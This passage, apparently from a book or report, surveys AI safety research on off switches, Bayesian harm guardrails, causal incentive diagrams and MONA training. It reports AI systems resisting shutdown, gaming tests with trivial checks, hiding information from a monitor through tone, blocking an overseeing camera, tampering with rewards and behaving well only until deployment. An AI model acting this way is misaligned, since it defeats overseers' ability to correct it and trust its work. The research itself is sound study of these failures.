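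The same group, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), applied this idea to shutdown in *The Off-Switch Game*. In the game, a robot is considering an action whose value to a person is uncertain. It can act at once, which bypasses the person; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to switch it off.

Suppose the robot assigns probability 0.6 to the action being worth +10 to the person and 0.4 to it being worth −10, and the person knows which value is correct.

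| Robot's choice | If the action is good | If the action is bad | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Propose and wait | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Waiting is best because a rational person stops only the bad action. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that if the person is rational, the robot never does worse by waiting, and it does strictly better if it thinks the action could be either good or bad. They compare this with a standard result of decision theory, that free information never lowers the expected utility of someone who uses it rationally. The off switch is useful to the robot because the person's choice carries information. If lightning rather than a person might switch the robot off, waiting would only reduce the 2 points the robot expects from acting.

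People make mistakes, however. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

This falls below 2, the value of acting at once, when e exceeds 0.4. With these payoffs, a robot that leans towards acting will wait only if the person's error rate is lower than the probability that the action is bad. A robot that is 95 percent sure of the action will ignore anyone who errs more than 5 percent of the time, and a robot that is completely sure will ignore anyone who ever errs.

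Sometimes we don't want a robot to defer to a human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. But a robot becomes more certain as it learns, so it has less reason to defer, which is dangerous if it is confident and wrong.

Designers can't solve this by making the robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants. A robot with no idea what people want doesn't know which action to propose, and the loss in value grows as it has more actions to choose from. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that the off switch is the robot's only source of information in their model. If the robot had another source, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed from that source and then decide for itself whether to act.

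### Carey's objection

The theorem assumes that the robot's posterior is correct. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), Ryan Carey, who later worked on causal models of AI safety, showed what can happen when it isn't. In one of the paper's games, a robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50 to the person. Only the person knows which. But one robot in ten has a sign error in its code, so it calculates +54 when the true value is −50.

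A faulty robot believes the risky action is worth either 2 or 54, so it prefers that action to the safe one whatever the person recommends. It loses the person 50 points in 5 percent of games, an average loss of 2.5 points per game. Since the person can never gain more than 2 points in a game, they lose points on average.

Adding an off switch doesn't help. When the person orders the faulty robot to shut down, it carries on because it values shutting down at 0 and continuing at either 2 or 54. Its uncertainty is useless as a safeguard because disobeying scores higher in every possibility it considers.

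Carey then tried some fixes. If the programmers hard-code obedience, the person can ask for the safe action and shut down any robot that does something else, which is worth 0.9 on average. But a faulty robot will avoid the place where the switch works if it can. A large reward for shutting down makes the healthy robots shut down too. If the reward exactly matches what the robot would have earned otherwise, small incentives determine whether it stays controllable. It does if avoiding the switch would slightly reduce its reward, but not if it can reuse the switch's parts for a small gain.

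This objection is serious because people most need an off switch when something has gone wrong with the machine. Carey argued for a small, simple shutdown module that engineers could verify separately, in a machine with no incentive to remove it. He thought it feasible to describe such a machine as an assistance game but did not do so.

Carey argued that giving the robot a broader prior, which includes the possibility that its code is wrong, might not solve the problem. His reason was that nobody can compute with a prior over all possible worlds and values, so programmers will have to approximate, and the approximations may contain errors too.

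Russell's group made more progress on other weaknesses. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues found an exponentially faster way to solve assistance games, which also let them drop the assumption that the person is rational. In 2025 Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues at Berkeley trained an assistant that helps people build houses in Minecraft without being told the design. These results make assistance games more practical, but they don't protect against a robot whose model of human preferences leaves out the person's actual preferences.

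Even a correct model can leave the robot in doubt. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves a limit on how much a robot can infer from an action that suits more than one goal. Suppose a robot thinks it equally likely that a guest drinks only tea or likes tea and coffee equally. If the guest makes tea, the probability of "only tea" rises to at most two thirds, however rational the guest is. To remove the doubt, the guest would have to do something more informative, such as pouring the coffee away.

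### Pearl's objection

On Making Sense, Harris told Pearl about Russell's proposal, which he described as a machine that is always uncertain whether it has achieved our goals. Pearl called it "a nice frame" but saw nothing to prevent a new species of machine from bypassing such guidelines.

This overlooks that satisfying human preferences is the robot's goal in an assistance game, not a rule that restrains it. In the off-switch game, the robot waits for the person because it expects to achieve more that way, so it has nothing to gain from bypassing them. It would bypass them only if it had a different goal, such as the curiosity that Pearl fears.

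It might well have one. The robot in a mathematical game has whatever goal is written down for it, but developers train large neural networks and can't be sure what goals result. Assistance games specify the goal a machine should have, but not how to give a neural network that goal. Pearl's objection doesn't refute the theorem, but it is a good reason not to expect the theorem to apply to the machines companies are building.

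### Bounding the probability of harm

Another old idea is to build an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) warns that even a perfectly isolated oracle can affect the world through its answers, for instance by persuading its keepers to release it. One remedy it proposes is to limit the oracle to a short list of answers that people believe are safe. That approach assumes the oracle wants to escape, whereas Bengio would rather build one that doesn't want anything and use it to check the actions of other AI systems.

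Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, worked out how such a check could use a posterior. They start from a list of theories, each of which gives probabilities for everything the system might observe and for the harm that an action might cause. Suppose three theories remain plausible:

| Theory | Posterior | Probability that the action causes harm |
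|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 1% |
| B | 20% | 10% |
| C | 10% | 50% |

The ordinary Bayesian estimate is the weighted average, 7.7 percent. A guardrail with a 10 percent limit would allow the action. But if theory C is true, the action has a 50 percent chance of causing harm. Bengio and colleagues compare the average to a committee vote in which the one member who is right may be outvoted. It is safer to use the estimate from the most pessimistic theory that is still credible.

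Their simplest result concerns observations drawn independently from the same distribution. It assumes that the true theory is on the list with a prior above zero, and that no two theories predict exactly the same data. As observations accumulate, the true theory then eventually becomes the most probable one. They multiply each theory's posterior by the probability of harm under it and pick the theory with the largest product, here C. Once the true theory is the most probable, the probability of harm under C is at least as high as under the true theory, because C has at least as large a product and no larger a posterior.

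The result doesn't establish how much data is enough, and an AI that acts in the world doesn't receive independent draws, because its actions change what it sees. Bengio and colleagues therefore proved a second bound that doesn't assume independence. It relies on the fact that evidence rarely pushes the probability of the true theory far below its starting value. With probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior. For example, if the true theory starts with a probability of 10 percent, the chance that its posterior ever falls below 0.5 percent is at most 5 percent.

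A guardrail can therefore keep every theory that is still credible and use the highest probability of harm among them. It ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and those ranked above it. With α at 0.05, it keeps all three theories in the table and reports 50 percent. With α at 0.15, it drops C and reports 10 percent. If α is below δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the reported figure is never below the true probability of harm. The designers don't know which theory is true, so they don't know its prior and have to guess how small α should be.

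This bound deals sensibly with the problem that troubled Pearl. In the smoking example, the records can't distinguish the gene theory from the tar theory, so the guardrail keeps both if each starts with substantial prior probability. For compulsory smoking, it uses the tar theory's predicted disease rate of 50 percent rather than the gene theory's 35 percent. It therefore allows for the possibility that smoking is harmful, although it doesn't identify the cause of the disease.

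Both bounds fail if the truth isn't among the theories being considered. Bengio and colleagues give an example equivalent to tossing a fair coin when the only theories are that it favours heads and that it favours tails by the same amount. The posterior swings forever between near certainty in one false theory and near certainty in the other. Carey found much the same weakness in assistance games. In both cases, Bayes' rule can't recover a possibility that the prior has excluded.

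### The exploding slot machine

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten levers. Each lever has ten yes-or-no features, and its average payout is the number of its features that match a hidden pattern. The 1,024 possible patterns serve as the theories. If a single payout exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the game ends, so an agent looking for high payouts is drawn towards the most dangerous levers. The researchers ran 10,000 games with each guardrail, each lasting up to 25 pulls.

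When α was close to 0, the cautious guardrail rejected almost everything, so the agent rarely died but earned very little. When α was close to 1, it rejected few actions and the agent often died. In between, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the ordinary weighted average, sometimes a bit better or worse. To guarantee the bound with 95 percent probability, α would have to be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005, which is close to the end of the range where the guardrail rejected almost everything.

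The experiment therefore gives little reason to prefer the cautious guardrail to ordinary Bayesian averaging, at least in this game. It also shows that limiting the risk of each action doesn't limit the total risk. One guardrail had access to the true pattern, but with a limit of 10 percent per pull it still allowed many deaths, because an agent that takes a 10 percent risk 25 times has a 93 percent chance of dying.

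### Scientist AI

The slot machine example involves few enough theories for a computer to check them all. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed a system called Scientist AI that would apply similar principles to the whole world. One component would generate theories that explain the available data, and another would use them to answer questions with probabilities. Researchers could use the system to speed up science, to check the proposed actions of AI agents, and to help design more capable AI safely.

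They also argued that Scientist AI would become safer with more computing power. Its training would have a single best solution, the correct posterior, and more computation would bring the system closer to it. But if the prior or the data were misleading, more computation would bring it closer to a misleading posterior.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues published a more detailed design in July 2026, in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Their system estimates the probability that a sentence is true. Its theories are structural causal models written as computer programs, and its prior favours shorter programs.

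One of the design's two main safeguards against hidden goals concerns the training data. An ordinary language model learns to continue whatever text it is trained on, including text by people who lie or who are afraid of dying. Bengio's team would first rewrite the data so that measurements, proofs and the outputs of computer programs are presented as facts, and everything else is recorded as something somebody said. The predictor would learn that the Flat Earth Society made a certain claim in 2025, and would estimate separately whether the claim is true. It would also treat a sentence such as "I must not let them shut me down" as evidence about the speaker rather than an example to imitate.

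The other safeguard is "consequence-invariant" training, which does not reward a predictor for what happens after people use its answers. *AI Safety* (2026) explains that the predictor can forecast how an action would change the world, but training does not reward it for causing that change.

Some predictions affect what they predict. If a trusted system announces that a bank will probably fail, depositors may withdraw their money and make it fail, and if it announces that the bank is sound, the bank may survive. Either announcement would be accurate. In 2025, Bengio's team suggested asking the system about an imaginary world in which the system doesn't exist. That removes the problem but makes the answers less useful to people who intend to act on them. The 2026 design instead treats each announcement as an intervention in Pearl's sense, so the predictor can estimate what would happen after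 either one. A separate program then chooses between the self-fulfilling announcements according to rules that people can inspect.

### What LawZero has produced

Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero started in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers. LawZero released the 2026 safety argument a year later, and has also published *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical account by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues. They argue that agency requires intelligence, goals and the means to act, and that one can increase intelligence while limiting the other two.

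LawZero also lists an experiment on existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, and the models could easily identify the sentence. Given examples, the models could also learn to distinguish random noise from the dropout that developers use in training. That ability might let a model detect whether it is being trained, which would help a deceptive model behave well only during training.

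None of these publications reports results from a trained Scientist AI. In April 2026 Bengio told Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast that LawZero was pursuing two lines of experiments. In one, it trains small models from scratch and compares them with ordinary models of the same size. In the other, it adapts existing models, which is quicker but loses the mathematical guarantees. Training a full-sized system from scratch would cost billions of dollars. The 2026 paper sets out requirements for rewriting the training data but doesn't give a finished method for doing it.

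### Does approximate inference keep the guarantee?

The 2024 bounds assume that the guardrail uses the exact posterior, which nobody can calculate for theories of the whole world. Bengio's team plans to train a neural network to estimate the answers directly, and lists the effect of the network's errors as an open problem.

Even rare errors matter if an agent searches for them. Suppose a guardrail wrongly approves 1 percent of harmful actions. If an agent proposes 1,000 different harmful actions and the errors are independent, at least one will almost certainly get through. Even an agent with no malicious intent may learn to propose the kind of action that the guardrail misjudges, if training rewards it for getting actions approved.

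The 2026 paper approaches the problem differently. It asks how likely training is to produce a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would lead to serious harm even with the guardrail in place. Bengio and colleagues group possible predictors by how well they fit the training objective and prove, under certain conditions, that

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If one predictor in a million is dangerous and training makes such predictors at most 100 times more common, the probability of getting one is at most one in 10,000.

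These numbers are invented, because nobody has measured R or C for a real network. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because a difficult harmful plan would require the predictor to make coordinated errors, understating the danger on many separate questions. If a plan needed 40 such errors and each had an independent 50% chance, all 40 would occur together about once in a trillion times. They argue that C is small because consequence-invariant training never rewards a predictor for causing harm.

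The argument about R is plausible for a predictor that makes independent errors, but a neural network uses the same weights for every question. A single error, such as treating a certain virus as unable to infect people, could make it understate the danger on all 40 questions. Experiments are needed to find out whether dangerous predictors are really so rare.

The bound also doesn't cover harm from accidental, uncoordinated errors caused by too little data or computing power. Bengio and colleagues propose to handle these errors with safety margins and by having the system decline to answer when it is very uncertain. They reasonably point out that approximation errors don't by themselves make a predictor try to influence the world. But a guardrail also has to recognise harm, and the 2026 theorem doesn't guarantee that it will.

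A network may also hold information that its answers leave out. The design requires the predictor to reason through explicit sentences whose probabilities must be consistent with one another, which makes a false explanation harder to sustain. In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio accepted that this doesn't fully solve the problem. He thinks such a system might withhold knowledge but would not lie.

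Bengio also told Wiblin that the same model could serve as both agent and guardrail, which would address the danger of an agent that searches for errors because neither would be trying to outwit the other. That might work for an agent built from Scientist AI, but it doesn't help with the use he expects first, monitoring agents that other companies have trained.

### Can anyone specify harm?

All of these bounds treat harm as a binary variable that someone has to define. Bengio and colleagues suggest writing the definition in ordinary language and keeping a posterior over what it means. This is better than committing to one reading, but a cautious guardrail will apply the strictest credible reading. If there is a 30 percent chance that "injury" includes a surgeon's incision, the guardrail may block surgery.

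More data won't necessarily settle what "harm" means. People's statements about right and wrong enter the training data as records of who said what, and Bengio and colleagues accept that the system has no guarantee of converging to moral truth. Even if a predictor learned exactly what people consider harmful, those people could disagree, and the designers would still have to choose whose definition to use. Other researchers have proposed formal definitions of harm based on counterfactuals, which might narrow the choice.

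Measuring harm creates another problem. As long as the records are accurate, the theory that an event is harmful and the theory that it is recorded as harmful fit the data equally well. An agent guided by the second theory could avoid "harm" by tampering with the records. With a small enough α, the cautious guardrail keeps both theories. If tampering counts as harm under the true theory, the guardrail can reject the first attempt, before any record is wrong. An ordinary average would instead give the true theory only part of the weight.

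### Turning a predictor into an agent

A predictor that only answers questions has limited commercial appeal, since companies want systems that do things. Bengio told Wiblin that one can make an agent out of an honest predictor by asking it which action is likely to achieve the user's goal safely and taking that action. He believes this agent can have the same kind of safety guarantee, but the 2026 paper explicitly does not cover the safety of agents built on the predictor.

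Russell's coffee robot shows why the guarantee doesn't carry over automatically. Suppose a perfectly honest predictor estimates how likely the coffee is to arrive after each action the robot could take. The probability is slightly higher if the robot disables the person, so a program that picks the action with the highest probability will choose that one. The predictor has no goals, but the predictor and the program together behave like the original robot.

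Developers could also reintroduce goals through the versions of a predictor they keep. The design forbids them from choosing between versions based on what happened after people used them. Observations of those effects may be used only as data for a later training run. A company that kept the versions its customers liked best would break this rule without changing the training code, and over many generations it might select predictors that please or influence people.

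Bengio's approach still has an advantage over ordinary training. People choose the goal and write it down where others can inspect it, and an honest predictor would show that the plan involves disabling somebody. In Russell's approach, the robot's uncertainty about human preferences is supposed to make it hesitate. An agent built from Scientist AI would instead depend on the guardrail, which would stop it from pressing the button only if the definition of harm covered the button's effects.

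## Finding an agent's incentives with causal diagrams

A causal influence diagram is a causal graph with added nodes for an agent's decisions and its utility. Researchers use it to find the variables that an agent could gain by influencing, so that they can change the design if the agent ought to leave one of them alone. For example, anyone who drew Russell's coffee robot with arrows from the button to the off switch and from the off switch to the coffee could see that the robot could gain by influencing its off switch. They could see this before building the robot and without knowing any probabilities.

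### From decision analysis to machine incentives

Ronald Howard and James Matheson described influence diagrams in 1984 as an aid for people making hard decisions. An oil company, for instance, could draw nodes for the oil underground, the result of a seismic test, the decision to drill and the profit, and then calculate whether the test was worth its price. In 2003 Brian Milch and Daphne Koller, who later called the control problem premature, extended the diagrams to represent games, in which several decision-makers have separate utilities.

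Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, used the diagrams the other way round. They started with what a machine was supposed to maximise and tried to predict what it would seek to find out and to influence. This required every arrow to be causal, whereas earlier authors had often required that only for variables downstream of the decision.

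Tom Everitt and Ryan Carey then founded the Causal Incentives Working Group, with members from DeepMind, Oxford and the University of Toronto. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, where Carey worked, dates the founding to late 2020, while Carey's CV gives 2021. Carey was writing a doctorate in statistics at Oxford under Robin Evans, a specialist in graphical models, so the group had a direct link to academic causal inference. The group's website lists later papers on causal definitions of agents, deception and human control.

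Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, had already used Pearl's graphs for a different purpose. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it expects you to leave behind a second box containing a thousand dollars. If you treat your choice as an intervention, it can't change the prediction, so you take both boxes and probably find the closed one empty. In *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), Yudkowsky added a node for the result of the computation that you and the predictor both carry out. Setting that node changes both the prediction and the choice, so an agent that reasons this way takes only the closed box and gets the million. Yudkowsky was asking how an ideal agent should choose, whereas the working group assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and asks which variables it would use to do so.

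### Four kinds of incentive

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) defined four concepts for diagrams with a single decision and gave a graphical test for each. An arrow from a variable into the decision means that the agent sees that variable before it decides. The arrow is useless if the variable carries no information about the agent's utility beyond what its other observations provide. Several of the tests begin by deleting the useless arrows.

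| Concept | Question about a variable X | Graphical test |
|---|---|---|
| Value of information | Could the agent do better if it saw X before deciding? | If we add an arrow from X to the decision, it is not useless |
| Response incentive | Does every optimal policy depend on X? | A directed path leads from X to the decision after we delete the useless arrows |
| Value of control | Could the agent do better if it could set X itself? | A directed path leads from X to the utility after we delete the useless arrows |
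| Instrumental control incentive | Could the agent gain by using its decision to influence X? | A directed path leads from the decision through X to the utility |

The first and third concepts come from decision analysis. The second and fourth were new.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the first two with a university that uses a program to predict applicants' grades. In their example, race influences which high school a student attends, the school influences the quality of education, and that influences the grade. Gender doesn't affect grades. The program sees each applicant's school and gender, and its utility is the accuracy of its predictions.

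The arrow from gender to the prediction is useless, so the program has no incentive to respond to gender. It does have a response incentive on race, because race affects the school and the school helps it predict the grade. Everitt and colleagues proved that a response incentive on a sensitive variable such as race exists exactly when every optimal policy is counterfactually unfair, meaning that changing the person's race would sometimes change the decision.

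Race has no value of information here, since the program already sees the school and would learn nothing more about the grade from race. If the university hides the school from the program, the response incentive on race disappears, but race gains value of information. The program would therefore treat applicants fairly until something in its data revealed their race.

Value of control ignores what the agent is able to do. The program might predict better if it could send every applicant to the same school, but its predictions have no effect on where they went. An instrumental control incentive requires that the agent can influence the variable and that doing so affects its utility. The formal definition uses a counterfactual inside another counterfactual. Let X_d be the value that X would take if the agent made some alternative decision d. There is an instrumental control incentive on X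 if, for every optimal policy and some d,

E[U with X set to X_d] ≠ E[U]

given what the agent has observed. On the left, the agent keeps its optimal decision, but X behaves as if the agent had chosen d. If that changes the expected utility, part of what the agent gains or loses by its decision comes through X.

Everitt and colleagues proved that all four tests are sound and complete. A test is sound if, whenever it finds no incentive, no model with that graph has one, whatever the numbers. It is complete if, whenever it finds an incentive, at least one model with that graph has it. So a missing path rules out an incentive, but a path shows only that one is possible. No test could do better using only the graph.

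### The recommendation example

The best-known use of these tests concerns a system that chooses posts to show a user and tries to maximise clicks. The designers want it to suit the user's interests but not to make the user more predictable by changing their opinions. The graph has five nodes and these arrows:

- original opinions → model of opinions → posts shown
- original opinions → influenced opinions
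- posts shown → influenced opinions → clicks
- posts shown → clicks

The posts shown are the decision and the clicks are the utility. Applying the tests gives the following possible incentives:

| Variable | Value of information | Response incentive | Value of control | Instrumental control incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original opinions | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Model of opinions | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
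| Influenced opinions | Comes too late | No | Yes | Yes |
| Clicks | Comes too late | No | Yes | Yes |

The incentive to influence clicks is what the designers wanted. The incentive to influence opinions comes from the path posts → influenced opinions → clicks. Some invented numbers show how it works. Suppose that a user starts out moderate, that calm posts leave them moderate and that polarising posts make them partisan. They click with these probabilities:

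| | Moderate user | Partisan user |
|---|---|---|
| Calm posts | 50% | 20% |
| Polarising posts | 40% | 80% |

The system expects a click rate of 50 percent with calm posts and 80 percent with polarising ones, so it shows polarising posts. We can check for the incentive by keeping the polarising posts but holding the user's opinions where calm posts would have left them. The click rate then falls from 80 to 40 percent, so the system has an instrumental control incentive on influenced opinions. In this example, the system chooses polarising posts only because they change the user's opinions, since a user who stayed moderate would click on them less often than on calm posts.

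Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the system for clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original opinions, instead of for real clicks. In the new graph, the utility depends on the posts and on that model. The posts still change the user's opinions, but no arrow leads from the changed opinions to the utility, so the system has no incentive to change them. With the numbers above, the predicted click rate is 40 percent for polarising posts and 50 percent for calm ones, so the system shows calm posts. It still has an incentive to find posts the user would like, because they raise predicted clicks.

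In this example, the change lowers the company's click rate by 30 percentage points, which may be enough to stop the company from adopting it. The change also requires a model that predicts what the original user would have clicked on. Everitt and colleagues suggest training one to predict the clicks each post would get if the user saw it on its own. That may be difficult for a platform whose data all come from people who have been reading its posts for years.

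The new system also has no reason to learn about the user. In the first graph, the user's original opinions had value of information because the system's model of them might be incomplete. In the second, the model alone determines the reward, so information beyond what the model contains would not help. If the user's opinions change for reasons unrelated to the system, it will keep catering to the old ones until somebody updates the model.

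Removing the incentive doesn't keep the user's opinions from changing either. If moderate users clicked on polarising posts 55 percent of the time, the new system would show those posts because the user liked them to begin with, and the user would still become partisan.

### Off switches and reward tampering

Everitt, Carey and colleagues, in *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, summarise how the group applied the tests to other safety problems. In one problem, a user sometimes overrides an agent's actions or switches it off. The group compared several reinforcement learning algorithms and found that they make different causal assumptions.

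Black-box optimisation, such as an evolutionary method, tries out whole policies and keeps the ones that score best, so it takes account of every causal effect, including the effect of being interrupted. Q-learning estimates the value of each action on the assumption that the agent will be free to choose the best action next, so it ignores future interruptions. An algorithm called SARSA comes in two versions, depending on whether it learns from the action the agent chose ("virtual") or from the one that actually happened after the user stepped in ("empirical"). The diagrams predict the following:

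| Algorithm | Tries to disable its off switch | Tries to hide its policy |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box optimisation | Yes | Yes |
| Empirical SARSA | Yes | No |
| Q-learning and virtual SARSA | No | No |

Experiments in small simulated worlds confirmed the predictions. In one, an agent had to behave well in a simulation before its designers would deploy it, and black-box optimisers behaved well until they were deployed, then behaved badly. This is good evidence that the diagrams can predict behaviour, at least for simple agents. The results also mean that nobody can draw the right diagram from the task alone, because the incentives depend on how the algorithm learns.

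The group also studied reward tampering, in which an agent raises its reward by interfering with whatever produces it, for example by rewriting its reward function or influencing the people who give it feedback. Other researchers had proposed several remedies without using causal diagrams. Everitt and colleagues drew diagrams of these remedies and found that each worked by removing a causal link between the agent's actions and the source of its reward.

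The remedies do this in two ways. Some judge future outcomes by the reward function the agent has today, much as the recommender uses a model of the original opinions. Such an agent has no reason to learn a better reward function, and its plans may conflict with the ones it makes after its reward function changes. Other remedies, including assistance games, tie the reward to a hidden variable that the agent has to infer but can't change, which brings back the difficulties with priors. The remedies came before the diagrams, which made this trade-off easier to see.

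The group extended its diagrams to several agents. In one example, a shop decides whether to offer a discount and a customer decides whether to buy. The customer might threaten to buy only at half price. The diagram lets one analyze the customer's decision separately at each price, which shows that a customer who really wants the product will pay full price, so the shop can ignore the threat. In the standard game tree, one can't separate out the customer's decision, so the usual method doesn't rule out the threat. The group hoped to build on this work to develop a theory of incentives for many agents.

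### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt turned the recommendation fix into a general method in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022). They call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a good reward for it and easy to harm it on purpose. A person's political beliefs are an example. Few people would want a company to specify which beliefs its recommender should encourage, so it is better to give the recommender no incentive to influence them.

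The method uses path-specific effects, which Pearl defined in 2001. The designers choose the paths through which the agent may pursue reward and cut every path from its actions to the delicate variables. They then score each action by the reward it would bring if the delicate variables developed as they would have under some default action. Because the agent's choice can't change the default, the agent can't raise its score by influencing those variables.

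In their simplest example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way brings a reward of 1 and the short way brings 10, but a person is blocking the short way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. A path-specific agent calculates its reward as if the person would stay where they are whatever it does. Pushing them therefore gains it nothing, so it takes the long way, even though its reward includes no penalty for pushing people.

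Farquhar and colleagues also tested an agent that took a random action 10 percent of the time and so sometimes pushed the person into the river by accident. The agent then took the short way, because the path was clear. The researchers consider this flexibility desirable in many cases. But the agent also had no reason to help the person out of the river, because it had no incentive to change the person's position.

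Pearl's ladder implies a theoretical difficulty for the method. The score is a counterfactual, since it combines one action's effects on some variables with another action's effects on the rest. Farquhar and colleagues point out that experiments generally can't determine such effects when they extend over more than one time step. Designers need a simulator or further assumptions. They can also approximate, for instance by assuming that the delicate variables don't change, as the recommender with a frozen model does. A poor approximation makes the agent less effective, but it still removes the incentive as long as the assumed values don't depend on the agent's actions.

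For a more realistic test, they simulated a platform with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users who clicked became more active, and all users became more interested in whatever they saw. Over 100 runs, path-specific training slowed the drift in users' preferences with no meaningful loss of accuracy and increased training time by less than 15 percent. But the drift didn't stop. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they showed people the same topics more often.

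The method therefore protects only what Farquhar and colleagues call "stable" variables, which an agent is unlikely to harm unless it has a reason to. They compare a stable variable to a puzzle box, which opens if someone presses the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already withstand pressure from many directions. But they acknowledge that stability seems hard to prove, and they designed their own simulation to be unstable.

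### Myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) proposed *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), a method for training language model agents. It is aimed at multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent takes an early action that sets up a later one and so earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want.

Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts each action to increase the sum of all the rewards that follow it:

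rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …

Here γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. If step 1 makes it easier to cheat at step 5, training reinforces step 1. MONA adjusts each action using only the reward at that step, which has two parts:

rᵢ (immediate reward) + rᵢ (approval)

The approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing what the action led to. An agent trained this way can still carry out long plans, but only because each step looked sensible to the overseer. The agent gets no reward for preparing a trick that the overseer doesn't understand.

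**Writing tests.** In the first of three experiments, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another model rewarded correct tests without checking whether they covered the problem. After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained model wrote trivial tests. Asked for a program that sorts a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA model wrote a program that sorted. It received less reward in training but did better on proper tests that neither model had seen. Both models were rewarded in the same way at each step, and only the horizon differed. The set-up was somewhat artificial, because Flash could already program and the researchers had to tell it to act as a bad programmer at the start.

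In the second experiment, the model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The researchers arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time. A correct decision earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one earned −1, so the best possible average score without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

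MONA scored about 0.4. Ordinary training scored higher, although the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. The researchers then changed only the nationality on each application, which is an intervention in Pearl's sense. The ordinary model's performance fell sharply, while MONA's did not change. The ordinary model had learned to encode nationality in its tone, describing an English applicant's finances more negatively than those of a Welsh applicant with the same figures.

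In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, rewarding the model for mentioning nationality. The model still encoded nationality in its tone without mentioning it. The researchers think earlier training had already made the model less likely to mention nationality, so the monitor probably didn't cause it to hide the information.

**Blocking a camera.** The third experiment used a small grid in which an agent earns a reward for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both in. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives figures from the data that the MONA team released:

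| Training | Blocks the camera and scores twice | Pushes in one box, as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% |

The approval in this experiment was nearly ideal, because the researchers calculated it from a policy that already did the task properly. Heath replaced it with approval from simple classifiers trained on examples. In the best run, the agent never blocked the camera, but it did the task as intended only 11.9 percent of the time. It trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million for the original agents. An agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat, so the run is weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe.

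In another test, Farquhar and colleagues started with an agent that always blocked the camera, and MONA training stopped it from doing so. This is evidence that MONA doesn't work only by making the agent less likely to discover that strategy.

MONA can also keep an agent from learning good actions that its overseer would not approve of. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol, which baffled expert commentators and later turned out to be brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would have been unlikely to learn that move, because an overseer would not have approved of it. The researchers proved that MONA performs at least as well as an expert if the approval comes from an accurate estimate of how well that expert would do from the next position. But they did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, because they thought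 developers could still detect and correct those systems' reward hacking.

MONA doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step. In the programming task, for example, the model could write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer.

### How much the two methods owe to the diagrams

Designers define a path-specific objective by deleting arrows from a causal diagram. The proof that the incentive is gone uses the group's test for instrumental control incentives.

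MONA relies less on causal diagrams. Farquhar and colleagues build on Paul Christiano's 2014 proposal to train agents on an overseer's approval, and on work that rewards each step of a model's reasoning. The diagrams appear in one short section. Under ordinary training, paths lead from an action through every later state to a reward, while under MONA they end at the current step's reward and approval. A short proof then shows that an ordinary agent can have an instrumental control incentive on all later states and rewards, but a MONA agent can have one only on the current ones. None of the three experiments depended on this theorem, although the team thanked Everitt for conversations about applying the framework.

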